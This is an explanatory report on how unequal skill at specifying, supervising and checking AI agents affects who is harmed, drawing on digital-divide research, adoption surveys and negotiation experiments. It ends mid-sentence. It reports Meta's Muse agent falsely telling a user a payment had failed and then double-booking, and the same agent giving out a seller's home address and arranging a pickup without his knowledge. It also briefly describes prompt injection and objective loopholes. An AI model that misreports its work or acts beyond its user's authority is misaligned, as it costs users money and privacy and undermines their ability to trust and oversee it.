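# Unequal skill at delegating to AI agents and its effect on who gets safe outcomes

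## What is delegation to an AI agent, and what is a digital divide in skill?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as browsing, buying or editing files, towards a goal that a person has set. Delegation means giving an agent the authority to carry out a task and to decide how. The person still has to specify what they want and what is off limits, supervise the agent as it works, stepping in when needed, and check the result afterwards. Delegation skill is how well someone does these three things. In research on computers and the internet, "digital divide" refers to inequality in access to a technology, in the skill to use it, and in the benefits and harms that follow. For AI agents, the question is whether people who delegate badly also come to more harm.

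Consumer agents spread quickly in 2026. Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) described people using them to book dinner, plan trips and sort overfull inboxes. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* named Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots among the agents many people now use to find deals and make purchases. United announced the ban on 11 November 2026, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, so booking a hotel is a better example of delegation than booking a flight.

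### One hotel booking, three jobs

Suppose someone wants two nights at a seaside hotel, refundable, for no more than $500, and hands the booking to an agent.

The user first has to specify the task, and even simple terms can be ambiguous. The $500 might be the room rate or the full bill with taxes and fees. "Refundable" might mean cash back until the evening before, or a credit that expires in a year. A careful user settles both points and adds limits, such as making no payment without approval and opening no new accounts. A careless user types "book me a cheap hotel near the beach" and leaves the agent to fill in the rest, which it may well do without asking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the idea of a zone of indifference from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them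 over. It argues that current AI systems comply with any request that does not trigger a hard safety violation, which would include a vague request for a hotel.

While the agent works, the user supervises. The agent opens travel sites, compares rates, fills in forms and may send an approval prompt, a request for permission before it takes an action. The user has to notice that the rate on the screen is $40 cheaper because it is non-refundable. Someone who approves without reading is not really supervising. The agent may also encounter prompt injection, which is text planted in a page, message or file that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Too much supervision is also a failure, though a less serious one. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who watched over most of an agent's actions and found that the job took several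 times longer than doing it alone.

When the agent reports that it has finished, the user has to check, because the agent's own report is weak evidence. For a hotel booking, the hotel's confirmation, the cancellation terms and the card statement are better evidence. *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), Le Fil IA's machine-written French summary of an article by a reporter for The Information, describes how Meta's agent Muse misreported a booking. Muse displayed an error message saying that payment for two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica had failed and that the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through. When the reporter showed it a screenshot of the payment, Muse produced a confirmation number. But it had booked the same stay twice, and the hotel's staff had to cancel one booking to spare the reporter another $408 plus taxes and fees. A user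 who believed the error message might have booked again by hand.

A mistake in one part of delegation can show up in another. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, described a man who let Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. The agent negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out the man's home address and arranged a pickup, all without him realising that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or had acted on an authorisation he had already given. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, questioned how much access such agents should have at all. One could fault the user for leaving a limit unstated, or the product for needing that limit in the first place. We cannot tell from one incident which explanation is right, and neither account measured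 how skilled the seller was.

### Why an agent needs more from its user than a chatbot does

Mittal and colleagues distinguish chatbots, which supply information or recommendations for the user to act on, from agents, which do the work themselves. Users who act on a chatbot's answer have a chance to catch its errors along the way, a check that nobody had to design and that agents remove. If a chatbot suggests a hotel for the wrong weekend, the user can notice the mistake on the booking page, which shows the dates, before paying. If an agent makes the same mistake, it can charge the user's card before anyone has looked at the dates.

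How much that matters depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a delegated task, and two of them directly affect the user's position. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the task's effects. Drafting an email is reversible, while sending it to an outsider, executing a trade or deleting a database is not. Verifiability is how hard and costly it is to validate the outcome. The hotel booking is a mild case because the hotel can confirm the reservation and the user can pay for a refundable rate. A user who knows to ask for that rate has already limited the harm from most later mistakes, including failures to supervise the agent. The Marketplace seller had no such protection, because nobody can take back an address once it has been shared.

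An agent's ability to act matters more because no instruction covers every case. Mittal and colleagues argue that the agent must use discretion because people delegate in high-level, under-specified language such as "fix a piece of code". The agent uses discretion when it interprets and plans the task, chooses actions during the run, and decides what to report back. These stages correspond fairly well to the user's tasks of specifying, supervising and checking.

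Mittal and colleagues define an agentic delegation failure (delegation failure, for short) as an agent acting against the user's expectations of how the task should be done. Examples include exceeding the scope of the request, taking a consequential step without approval and falsely claiming to have finished. Simply being unable to solve a coding problem does not count. An agent can also complete the task and still commit a delegation failure. Mittal and colleagues cite work by Pochampally and colleagues, who found that users often regretted that an agent had overstepped its authority even when they rated the final output as successful.

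Under this definition, a failure depends on what the user expected, so someone who never thought about cancellation terms has no expectation for the agent to violate. That person could report fewer delegation failures than a more skilled user and still lose more money, which makes counts of reported failures an uncertain guide to harm.

Economists have long studied the human version of this situation as the principal–agent problem. A principal (a homeowner, say) hands a task to an agent (a builder) who has different motives and knows more about the work. The builder can cut corners or withhold information, so the homeowner has to rely on contracts, incentives and inspections. Tomašev and colleagues think this only partly fits AI. Most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, they write, although models have adopted one in controlled experiments. But designers can give a system an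 imperfect objective, and the system may then exploit loopholes in it, so its behaviour can depart from intent without any selfish motive. The information gap is much the same with AI, since the agent has processed the rate conditions and the user may never have opened the page. Unequal skill adds a difference between principals. Two people can have the same agent and differ widely in their ability to instruct it to pursue their own objective, which Imas, Lee and Misra call machine fluency, or in their ability to tell afterwards whether it did.

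### The three levels of the digital divide

Studies of the internet in the 1990s mostly divided people into those with access and those without, a gap researchers now call the first-level digital divide. In *Second-Level Digital Divide*, Hargittai (2002) argued that as most Americans came online, differences among users deserved attention, especially differences in skill. She defined skill as the ability to find information on the web efficiently and effectively.

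To measure skill apart from equipment, Hargittai brought a random sample of 54 internet users from a suburban New Jersey county to a university site in 2001. Participants could choose a PC or a Mac and one of three popular browsers, all on the same fast network. They looked for five things: local cultural events, music to play online, a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion, tax forms, and art by children. There was no time limit. Half of the participants (27 people) found all five. The fastest of these took 2.5 minutes in total, and the slowest took 30.3. Nearly everyone (94%) found the tax forms, but only 61% found the comparison of candidates.

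Everyone in the study had the same access, but their results differed. With only 54 participants, it is harder to say which groups did badly. Younger people did better than older people, and gender made no significant difference. People who had been online for two years or less completed 3.18 tasks on average, compared with about 4.5 for those with more experience, but the newcomers were also older. People with graduate degrees did better than those with only a college degree, but so did people with no degree, even after Hargittai excluded current students. Since 40% of the sample had a graduate degree, the spread of results in the wider population was probably larger.

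*A theory of the digital divide* (van Dijk, 2013) describes four kinds of access that people need in order: motivation, physical and material access, skills, and usage. In this theory, unequal positions in society (in work, education, age, gender) give people unequal resources, including free time and friends who can help. Those resources produce unequal access of all four kinds, which leads to unequal participation in society and reinforces the unequal positions.

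Van Dijk also reports a larger performance test he ran with van Deursen, in which more than 300 Dutch people spent an hour and a half on nine internet tasks. They completed 80% of the operational assignments (knowing the buttons), 72% of the formal ones (navigating), 62% of the information ones (searching, selecting and evaluating) and 25% of the strategic ones (using the internet to reach a personal or professional goal). Education was the most important factor, and better-educated people did better on every kind of skill. Men had rated their own skills higher than women had, but the tests showed no gender difference, which is a reason to distrust self-rated surveys of skill.

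An agent takes over the clicking and navigating, which most of the Dutch participants could manage. The user still has to decide what to aim for and judge the results, and these tasks look most like the skills on which participants did worst. This is an inference, since nobody in those tests had an agent, and an agent can also help with searching and comparing. Older people might even benefit, because those who could operate the medium did better than the young on information and strategic tasks, and an agent could do much of the operating for them.

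Time spent online was a poor guide to what people gained from it. By 2010, van Dijk notes, Dutch people with little education were spending more of their leisure time on the internet than the highly educated (3.2 hours a day against 2.6), but they used fewer applications, prominently chatting and gaming. In *The third-level digital divide*, van Deursen and Helsper (2015) gave the gap in outcomes its name. They found in a representative Dutch sample that people of higher social status still benefited more from the internet, and that the difference lay in what they achieved online rather than how extensively they used it. A press release on the study (LSE, 2016) listed disabled, retired and unemployed people and caregivers as those who gained least.

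These findings concern benefits, but the third level of the digital divide, the outcome divide, can also include the harms that matter for safety. *Beyond access*, a study of depression among older adults in China, measured this divide by whether internet users perceived at least one adverse consequence of their use across eight domains of daily life.

*Digitalization, Psychological Well-Being, and the Third-Level Digital Divide*, a survey study from China during the COVID-19 pandemic, points out that people with equal access and similar skills may still get unequal returns. Money and contacts can turn the same search into a better result. If less educated people lose more through their agents, weak delegation skill will be one of several possible explanations, and only a study that measures the skill itself could separate it from the others.

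### Where skill sits in "agentic inequality"

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, have carried the study of digital divides over to agents. By their title term they mean the gaps in power and results that can open up when some people cannot get an agent, or have worse or fewer agents than others. That gives three dimensions:

- **Availability** has two layers. Structural availability concerns whether an agent is on offer to a person at all, given the market, the law and the infrastructure. Accessibility concerns whether the person can use it in spite of its price, its language support, its usability and the limits of their own digital literacy.
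- **Quality** takes in an agent's core intelligence, speed, reliability, access to outside tools and disposition, for instance how aggressively it negotiates.
- **Quantity** is the number of agents a person or organisation can use. Several agents can pursue a task along several paths at once, though the returns may fall off sharply when the agents are much alike.

In their view, this divide differs from earlier ones in two ways. First, someone with many agents is more like the director of a workforce than the owner of a better tool. Second, agents compete directly with one another, bidding and negotiating for their users, so the outcome of a contest may depend on the agents rather than on the people they represent.

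Sharp and colleagues divide user skill between two parts of their scheme rather than making it a separate dimension. Digital literacy falls under accessibility, as a kind of entry requirement. The rest falls under what they call complementary factors, which include oversight of the agents, the user's domain knowledge and the ability to use agents strategically. They write that because these skills are unevenly distributed, the benefits people get can differ substantially even when formal access is equal. They also suggest that specialised technical skill may matter less as interfaces become more intuitive. They give dependence a similar supporting role. People with fewer alternatives are likely to rely on agents more heavily, which leaves them more exposed when an agent performs poorly or a service goes down.

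Treating skill as a complementary factor seems sensible in a theory about the distribution of power, but it gives skill too little attention for a study of safety. A firm with ten thousand capable agents has an advantage over a person with one, however well that person writes instructions. But two travellers who each have one copy of the same hotel agent, on the same subscription, are equal on all three of the framework's dimensions. One asks for a refundable rate with a cap on the total and then reads the hotel's confirmation, while the other asks for something cheap and takes the agent's word for the rest. If their losses differ over a year of such bookings, the framework can account for the difference only through a complementary factor, which is what safety researchers would want to measure.

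Unequal availability and unequal skill also call for different remedies. Sharp and colleagues suggest as possibilities a public agent or a subsidy for private ones. Either would improve availability, but neither would by itself teach anyone to set a spending limit. A more capable agent may correctly guess what a vague instruction meant, or may do more damage by acting on it. Researchers can find out which only by treating the user's skill and the agent's quality as separate variables.

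One can argue against singling out skill, because it tends to go with education and free time, and a user who skips the check may be competent but busy. Van Dijk also objects to explaining inequality by the attributes of individuals, because this easily leads to blaming them. His model counts the characteristics of the technology among the causes of unequal access, and he credits more usable hardware and software with reducing the gap in digital skills. Likewise, how much skill a person needs to use an agent depends on how much the agent demands of them, which a company can change. If Muse had needed the seller's separate approval before giving out a home address, the Marketplace pickup would have depended much less on how well he had specified his limits.

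## Who uses AI agents, and who has the skill to direct them?

The effect of unequal skill depends partly on who uses AI agents, since people who never use one cannot lose money through it. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* by Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) is the first large field study of who uses them. It covers Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity with a built-in agent that can send emails, edit documents and make purchases. The study uses data on millions of users from 9 July to 22 October 2025, and five of its six authors work at Perplexity.

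Yang and colleagues counted someone as an adopter after a single request that made the agent take control of the browser or act in another application, such as an email account. An ordinary web search did not count. They then divided each group's share of adopters by its share of all Comet users, so a ratio above 1 means that the group took up the agent more than Comet users in general did. A second ratio, which uses the number of requests instead, captures how heavily each group used the agent. Six of the fifteen occupational groups show the range:

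| Group | Share of Comet users | Adoption ratio | Usage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitality, events and tourism | 2.5% | 1.36 | 1.04 |
| Marketing and sales | 7.2% | 1.24 | 1.46 |
| Digital technology | 26.4% | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Students | 12.4% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Healthcare and human services | 4.9% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Public service and safety | 3.4% | 0.79 | 0.53 |

Technology workers were the largest group of adopters (28%) because they made up more than a quarter of Comet's users. They were barely more likely than other users to try the agent. Much of the selection by occupation seems to have happened earlier, when people decided whether to install an unfamiliar browser. A classifier also guessed people's occupations from their queries, so someone who kept asking about hotels could have ended up in the hospitality group. That may be why such a small group has the highest adoption ratio.

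Early users stood out more than any occupation did. People who got access on 9 July, mostly through a $200-a-month subscription, were twice as likely to adopt the agent as those who joined when Comet opened to everyone on 2 October, and on average they made nine times as many requests. But the July group had fifteen weeks to make them and the October group had less than three, so the extra time may explain much of the difference.

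Across countries, the number of adopters per million people rose steeply with GDP per capita (r = 0.85, both on a log scale) and with average years of education (r = 0.75). These correlations compare countries, so they do not show whether the better-educated people within a country are the ones using agents. Perplexity's researchers used no demographic data that could test this. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites studies of Claude and ChatGPT that found a similar link with GDP, but notes that nearly all such work covers US-based platforms.

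The Chinese trade column *Personal Agent，为什么都停在付款之前？* (智械岛, 2026) reports that one week after the launch of its second version, Ant Group's agent Lingguang had passed 20 million users by the company's own count. When the columnists tried it, Lingguang could monitor prices and choose a cinema seat, but it left the payment to the user. That step gives someone who delegates badly another chance to notice a mistake before paying.

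### The consumer agents of late 2026

Comet's users in 2025 had mostly gone looking for an AI browser. Meta, by contrast, promoted its agent Muse inside its other apps, which have 3.6 billion daily users, according to IT之家's *Meta AI助手Muse上线40天美国下载量破千万，仅11款应用曾达成该纪录* (2026). EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower that Meta was also putting 39% of its October advertising spending into Muse. Muse launched on 8 September and, by the same firm's estimates, passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days, which only 11 other apps had done.

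Downloads overstate how many people use AI agents. Muse had 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, and The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports, citing Meta's internal data, that just over 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week. Most people who try even a popular agent soon stop using it. Sensor Tower found that Muse retained 30% of its users after seven days and 23% after fourteen, and IT之家 notes that rival AI apps retained fewer (19% and 16%).

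None of these figures breaks users down by age, education or income. An app advertised to everyone on Facebook and Instagram probably attracts more people with little technical background than a $200 browser subscription did, but that is an inference from the marketing. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which analysed usage of OpenAI's coding and work agent Codex, found that adoption varied by job role and that individual users had often made it only a limited part of their routines.

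Demographic figures exist mainly for chatbots, which many more people use than agents. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the share of U.S. adults using chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in February 2026. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, of whom about 50 million pay, and describes the people running coding agents as a fraction of those paying users. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), fewer than 1% of Americans' open-ended answers about AI mentioned agents, but the survey took place seven months before Muse came out.

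Young adults are much more likely than older adults to use chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), 61% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, against 19% of those aged 65 and over, up from 33% and 4% in 2023. Young adults went from about eight times as likely to have used it to about three times as likely, while the difference grew from 29 to 42 percentage points. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes the age gap in AI use as narrowing, which fits the ratio in Pew's figures but not the difference in percentage points. Use also varies with income. Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) found that 47% of Americans with incomes under $50,000 had asked a chatbot a question, compared with 70% of those with incomes above $150,000. Men and women differed little, at 60% and 58%.

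The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calculated that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI at work, but only 40% have at least half. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) measured something closer to delegation. In its survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said that AI now handled at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. But the survey asked about AI in general, so a worker who pastes figures into a chatbot and reads the answer could count as delegating without giving an agent authority over anything.

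### What surveys of AI knowledge and skill found

Wang, Boerman and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence divide*, surveyed 1,088 Dutch people aged 16 to 92. The survey dates from June 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and concerns the AI that chooses what people see on news and entertainment sites. Participants judged four statements true or false (for example, that such sites show everyone the same content), then rated their own skill on six items and their liking for AI on three. The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers, and settled on five groups:

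| Group | Share of sample | Quiz answers correct (of 4) | Self-rated skill (1–5) | Mean age | Low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average users | 43.9% | 2.8 | 2.4 | 49 | 16% |
| Expert advocates | 24.7% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 42 | 9% |
| Expert sceptics | 15.2% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 56 | 22% |
| Unskilled sceptics | 9.3% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 62 | 42% |
| Neutral unskilled | 6.8% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 58 | 42% |

The "expert sceptics" disliked AI, but their knowledge and skill did not differ significantly from those of average users, so the label overstates their expertise. Compared with highly educated people, those with little education had 3.4 times the odds of being unskilled sceptics rather than average users (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.5) and 2.5 times the odds of being neutral unskilled (1.3 to 4.8). Each extra year of age raised the odds of being in either unskilled group by 2 or 3%, which roughly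 doubles them over thirty years. Both unskilled groups appeared again in a second survey of 1,425 people that November.

A larger American study found a similar pattern for education. Sai Wang of Hong Kong Baptist University and colleagues analysed answers from 10,087 US adults in a nationally representative Pew panel. According to the press release *Rich more likely to use AI study finds*, people with more education or income were more aware of AI, felt more familiar with it and used it more. Education was more closely tied to use than income was, though the release does not give the size of the differences. It also reports that feeling familiar with AI predicted people's awareness of where AI is used better than using it did.

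In Croatia, practice looked more important than age or gender. Čavar, Brezovec and Dubreta (2026), in *Who Did AI Leave Behind?*, asked a nationally representative sample of about 500 people whether they had sufficient knowledge of tools such as ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who never used such tools averaged 1.98 and frequent users 3.37. Averages also fell with age, from 3.37 among those aged 15 to 24 to 2.37 among those over 55. In an analysis that included both factors, frequency of use on its own accounted for 14.6% of the variation in perceived knowledge and age for 4.7%. Gender made no difference to any of the answers once the researchers controlled for age and use.

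Čavar and colleagues conclude that the divide has more to do with what people do than with who they are, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. They compared people by gender, age and place of residence but left out education, the factor that stood out in both the Dutch and the American results. They also split age only into under 35 and over, which makes it a weaker predictor than it might have been. Even so, age explained slightly more of the variation than use did (6.4% against 5.2%) in answers about whether people would need help to master AI tools. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already feel capable are more likely to keep using a tool.

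### Do experienced users get better, or do the weaker ones leave?

If practice builds skill, the gap might shrink as newcomers gain experience. For *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, sampled a million conversations from one week in February. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed.

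That gap has three plausible explanations, but only one can be properly tested with the data, which is that experienced users bring easier or better-suited tasks. They used Claude more for work, and the tasks with the most experienced users included AI research and revising manuscripts, while newer users asked for haikus and sports scores. When Anthropic compared people only within the same narrow type of task, the gap fell to about 3 points. When it also adjusted for the model, the country and the kind of use, the gap was about 4. The choice of task therefore explains some of the gap but probably not most of it, although requests in the same category can still differ a lot in difficulty.

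Another possibility is that early users differed from later ones from the start. Programmers, for instance, tended to sign up first. Anthropic acknowledges this and the related problem of survivorship bias, since the data leave out people who signed up a year ago and gave up.

Survivorship alone could make long-term users more successful than newcomers. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all new users succeed in 65% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 55%, and nobody ever improves. Newcomers as a whole then succeed 60% of the time. If the weaker half quits within six months, the remaining users succeed 65% of the time, a 5-point gap without any learning. Real users who quit would be less neatly sorted by skill, but a great many can quit, as Muse's retention figures show.

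Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, favours another explanation, that people learn with practice. He told Axios, in *America's next class war*, that the analysis "shows you can develop skills" for getting more value out of a language model, and that the effect grows stronger the longer someone has used Claude. Learning would produce that pattern, but it would also appear if unsuccessful users kept leaving, since fewer of them would remain each month. To tell the two explanations apart, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first week and include those who leave.

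Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it may have mistaken users who accepted a wrong answer for users who got a right one. If newcomers accept wrong answers more often, the true gap is larger than the one Anthropic measured. Most importantly for delegation, the data came largely from conversations, not from tasks in which an agent spent money or sent messages. Experienced users were also less likely than newcomers to hand Claude a whole task with a single instruction, and more likely to work through it in several rounds. The Economic Index is decent evidence that experienced users get somewhat more out of a chatbot, but it provides little evidence about whether they are safer with an agent.

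### Self-ratings and tests of skill

The skill reported in these surveys is mostly self-rated. The Dutch survey also included a quiz, and the correlation between quiz scores and self-rated skill was 0.34, so one accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Members of the two unskilled groups gave themselves nearly the lowest possible rating on every item, yet they answered about two of the four quiz questions correctly, compared with 3.5 for the expert advocates.

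A low correlation does not prove that people misjudge themselves, because the quiz tested what they know about recommendation systems, while the ratings concerned what they can do, such as finding the setting that turns personalisation off. The quiz was also coarse, with only four questions. Still, there is good reason to distrust self-ratings, particularly when comparing men and women. Men in the Dutch survey had about 1.6 times women's odds of being expert advocates, a group defined largely by high self-ratings, but in Croatia men were slightly more likely than women to say they would need help. In the earlier Dutch performance tests, men rated their internet skills higher than women did but performed no better, which suggests that neither result is strong evidence of a gender difference in skill.

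Estimates of how many people use AI depend on how they are asked. In February 2026, Pew estimated that about half of Americans ever use chatbots. In May, SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found that 65% had used an "AI platform" in the past week. Use could hardly have grown that much in three months, so some of the difference must come from the wording or the sample. Skill is harder to define than use, so answers about it are probably at least as sensitive to wording.

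In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 participants attempt representative tasks with two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Participants were generally impressed but ran into serious usability problems, some of which arose because the agents' abilities did not match what people had imagined. This is direct evidence that ordinary users struggle with agents, but the sample is too small to show whether older or less educated users struggle more. The study also does not score each participant's skill, because it was designed to assess the agents.

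A test of delegation skill could follow Hargittai's test of web users. Researchers would give a broad sample of people the same agent and the same hotel to book, include a non-refundable rate among the options, and have the agent report success when it had not met one of the conditions. They could then score each person's instructions, when the person stepped in, and whether they caught the false report. None of the surveys described here does this. They measure use, knowledge and confidence, which are probably related to delegation skill, though nobody has shown how closely.

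### Which groups look less skilled

The evidence is strongest for people with little education. They were more likely to fall into the low-scoring groups in the Dutch survey, they use AI less in the American data, and education was the most important factor when Dutch researchers tested people on real internet tasks. These results come from different methods and technologies, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one questionnaire. They support moderate confidence that less educated people will on average also be worse at directing agents, though how much worse is unknown.

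The effect of age is less clear. Older people use chatbots less, know less about AI and feel less able to manage it alone. But in the Dutch performance tests, older people who had the basic operating skills did better than younger people at the kind of judgement that using an agent still requires. Low confidence might even protect people who respond to it by checking more. Surveys in which older users mostly describe themselves are not enough to show that they delegate poorly.

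The evidence suggests that newcomers have a small disadvantage, of a few percentage points in chatbot conversations, and some of that may reflect who keeps using chatbots. There is no good evidence of a gender difference. People with low incomes and people in poorer countries use AI less, but none of these studies isolates the effect of either factor on skill. The few people who do use AI in poorer countries may be unusually expert. Anthropic found that early adopters in these countries often bring complex technical work to Claude, and that casual use comes later, as more people sign up.

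If agents follow the same course, the average skill of their users will fall as agents spread, even if no individual's skill declines. Studies of people who used agents in 2025 would then underestimate how much trouble later users have. Muse's growth makes this urgent to measure, and Meta is better placed to do so than any outside researcher because it can see both who its users are and what they ask for.

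## How much does the wording of instructions change what a person gets?

No study has scored a broad sample of people on all three jobs of delegation, but two experiments have examined the first job, specifying. Both had people's agents bargain with one another and measured the results in dollars. In the first experiment, who wrote the instructions accounted for most of the variation in outcomes. In the second, instructions about how to bargain had no detectable effect, but the choice of AI model did.

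### One used car and $4,000 to divide

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the economists Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. If the talks failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could go to a dealer and pay $22,000. Any price in between would leave both sides better off than with no deal, with a combined gain, or surplus, of $4,000. At $19,000, for instance, the buyer would gain $3,000 and the seller $1,000.

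Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's. The researchers asked for a "strategic playbook" that would still work if details such as the price range changed, and showed everyone good and bad examples. According to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on Imas's talk, also titled *Agentic Interactions*, the bad examples set strict boundaries such as a minimum or maximum price, and the good ones described a strategy and an overall goal. Participants could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their final versions.

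Everyone had the same goal, because the bonus depended only on the surplus their agents won. If people had been selling their own cars, someone might have accepted a low price to sell quickly, and an outsider could not have known whether the low price came from that choice or from a badly written instruction.

eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers and uses the experiment to promote them, gives further details on its page *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*. The page reports that 299 people took part in the agent version and 304 in a comparison in which each person took one role and bargained directly, in real time, over the same car. In the agent version, the researchers put every playbook into the same template, ran all the agents on the same model, and paired buyers' agents with sellers' agents in a round-robin tournament, with up to 12 rounds of offers in each negotiation.

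Imas, Lee and Misra found that the agents' negotiation results were, if anything, more spread out than the humans', even though the agents all used the same model. eLLMo puts the difference in variance at 16.5%. Variance is measured in squared dollars, so the typical distance from the average was only about 8% larger in dollars.

The pattern of deals changed more than the overall spread did. According to eLLMo, about 35% of human deals split the surplus evenly, but only about 14% of the agents' deals did, and a meaningful share of them left the seller with almost nothing. In Empiricrafting's podcast interview *Alex Imas*, Imas said this was because people follow a norm of splitting the difference and agents don't. A few participants had told their agents to finish by proposing a 50/50 split, and those agents did.

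### How much of the result came from the author

Who wrote the two playbooks explained about 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus. The researchers could estimate this because each playbook faced many opponents. Suppose one seller's agent wins around $2,700 against a wide range of buyers, while another, running on the same model, wins around $1,300 against the same buyers. Because the gap persists across opponents, the researchers would attribute it to the people who wrote the two sellers' playbooks. The other 27% is variation that these averages don't explain, including the model's randomness.

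Imas and colleagues also converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found that the embeddings explained 63% of the variation. The gap between this figure and the 73% is probably content that the embeddings didn't capture. Participants' measured characteristics, including demographics, personality, attitudes to risk and negotiating experience, explained 16.9%. The agents never saw this information, so any influence participants had must have come through the text of their prompts. The three percentages describe the same variation in different ways, so they can't be added together.

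The 16.9% figure suggests that age and schooling are poor ways to identify weak delegators. In this experiment, reading a person's prompt would have predicted how well their agent would do much better than even detailed knowledge of the person.

eLLMo reports that women did worse than men as sellers when people bargained directly, but agents written by women did better than agents written by men in the same role. The reversal must have come from how people wrote, though the result does not show why they wrote differently. Because it concerns one role in one kind of negotiation, it does not justify concluding that women are better at delegating. It does suggest that someone's record as a negotiator may not predict how well their agent negotiates.

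The 73% is best understood as an upper limit on the effect of skill, because each person submitted only one playbook per role. A good phrase would help against every opponent, so someone who happened to hit on one would look as capable as someone who could write a good playbook every time. To separate lasting ability from a lucky draft, the researchers would need several playbooks from each person, written on different days.

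Differences in effort are another possible explanation. The bonus was the average of a participant's two surpluses divided by 1,000, so even a perfect result in both roles would have paid only $4. Some people presumably ran many simulations while others submitted their first attempt. Those who made little effort for such a small bonus might try harder if the deal involved their own car.

### Machine fluency and specification hazard

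In this experiment, an instruction writer showed machine fluency (the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own objective) if their agents consistently won more of the surplus. Imas, Lee and Misra report that fluency varied significantly between people and that individual characteristics predicted it.

eLLMo describes machine fluency differently, as the systematic 83% of variation that measured characteristics leave unexplained. That figure is too high. If 27% of the variation did not trace back to the authors at all, no more than 56% can be an unmeasured quality of theirs, and some of that will be luck and effort. eLLMo also reports that participants instructed buyers' agents more effectively than sellers' agents. Fluency may therefore depend on the task, in which case a person who is good at instructing an agent to book hotels might still be bad at instructing one to sell furniture.

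Imas attributes these differences to the way the wording of a message calls up different personas in a language model, which changes how it behaves. Two people can therefore give an agent the same facts and the same goal, and one of them can unknowingly get a more timid negotiator. If the model worked like a database or a conventional algorithm, only the budget in "you have $10,000, spend it on a car" would count, and the buyer would get the same negotiation however the rest of the message read.

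They call the risk of instructing an agent in this way "specification hazard." Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not cover everything that might happen, and in practice nearly every contract is incomplete. With a human agent, the main worry is shirking, which economists call moral hazard, and the usual remedy is to tie pay to results. An AI agent receives no pay, and it fills the gaps in its instructions according to objectives that came from its training and that its user cannot inspect. The outcome then depends less on incentives than on whether the agent interprets the instruction as the user meant it. In eLLMo's example, an agent told to get the best deal possible might take this to mean avoiding conflict or finishing in as few rounds as it can.

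Everyone who delegates in words faces specification hazard. Machine fluency is a trait of the person, and a fluent user reduces the hazard by leaving fewer gaps in the instructions, or by leaving them where the agent is likely to guess correctly. The experiment is consistent with this account but did not test it directly. The researchers recorded how much surplus each agent won, and an agent can win little either because it misread its instructions or because it faithfully carried out a poor strategy.

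Outside the laboratory, a person's objective is also harder to identify. In the same interview, Imas described an ongoing study in which people make choices for themselves and then program an agent to make the same kind of choices. They tend to give the agent the preferences they wish they had. For example, they want it to choose better information than they do. An agent could follow such an instruction exactly and still buy something its user would not have bought.

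### Project Deal: same people, different models

In the second experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded people's real belongings. Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025 and gave each of them a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic used the answers to write custom instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the office's Slack, and nobody could intervene until they had finished.

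Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus runs was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants later met to hand over the goods. Participants learned which run was real, and that the models differed, only after a survey.

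Random assignment meant that Anthropic could compare the same person, with the same belongings and the same instructions, under two models. People with Opus completed 2.07 more deals on average (p = 0.001, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real effect). Anthropic could not randomise what people asked for, but it had Claude read the interviews and pick out those who wanted aggressive bargaining. Its estimates for the two influences were:

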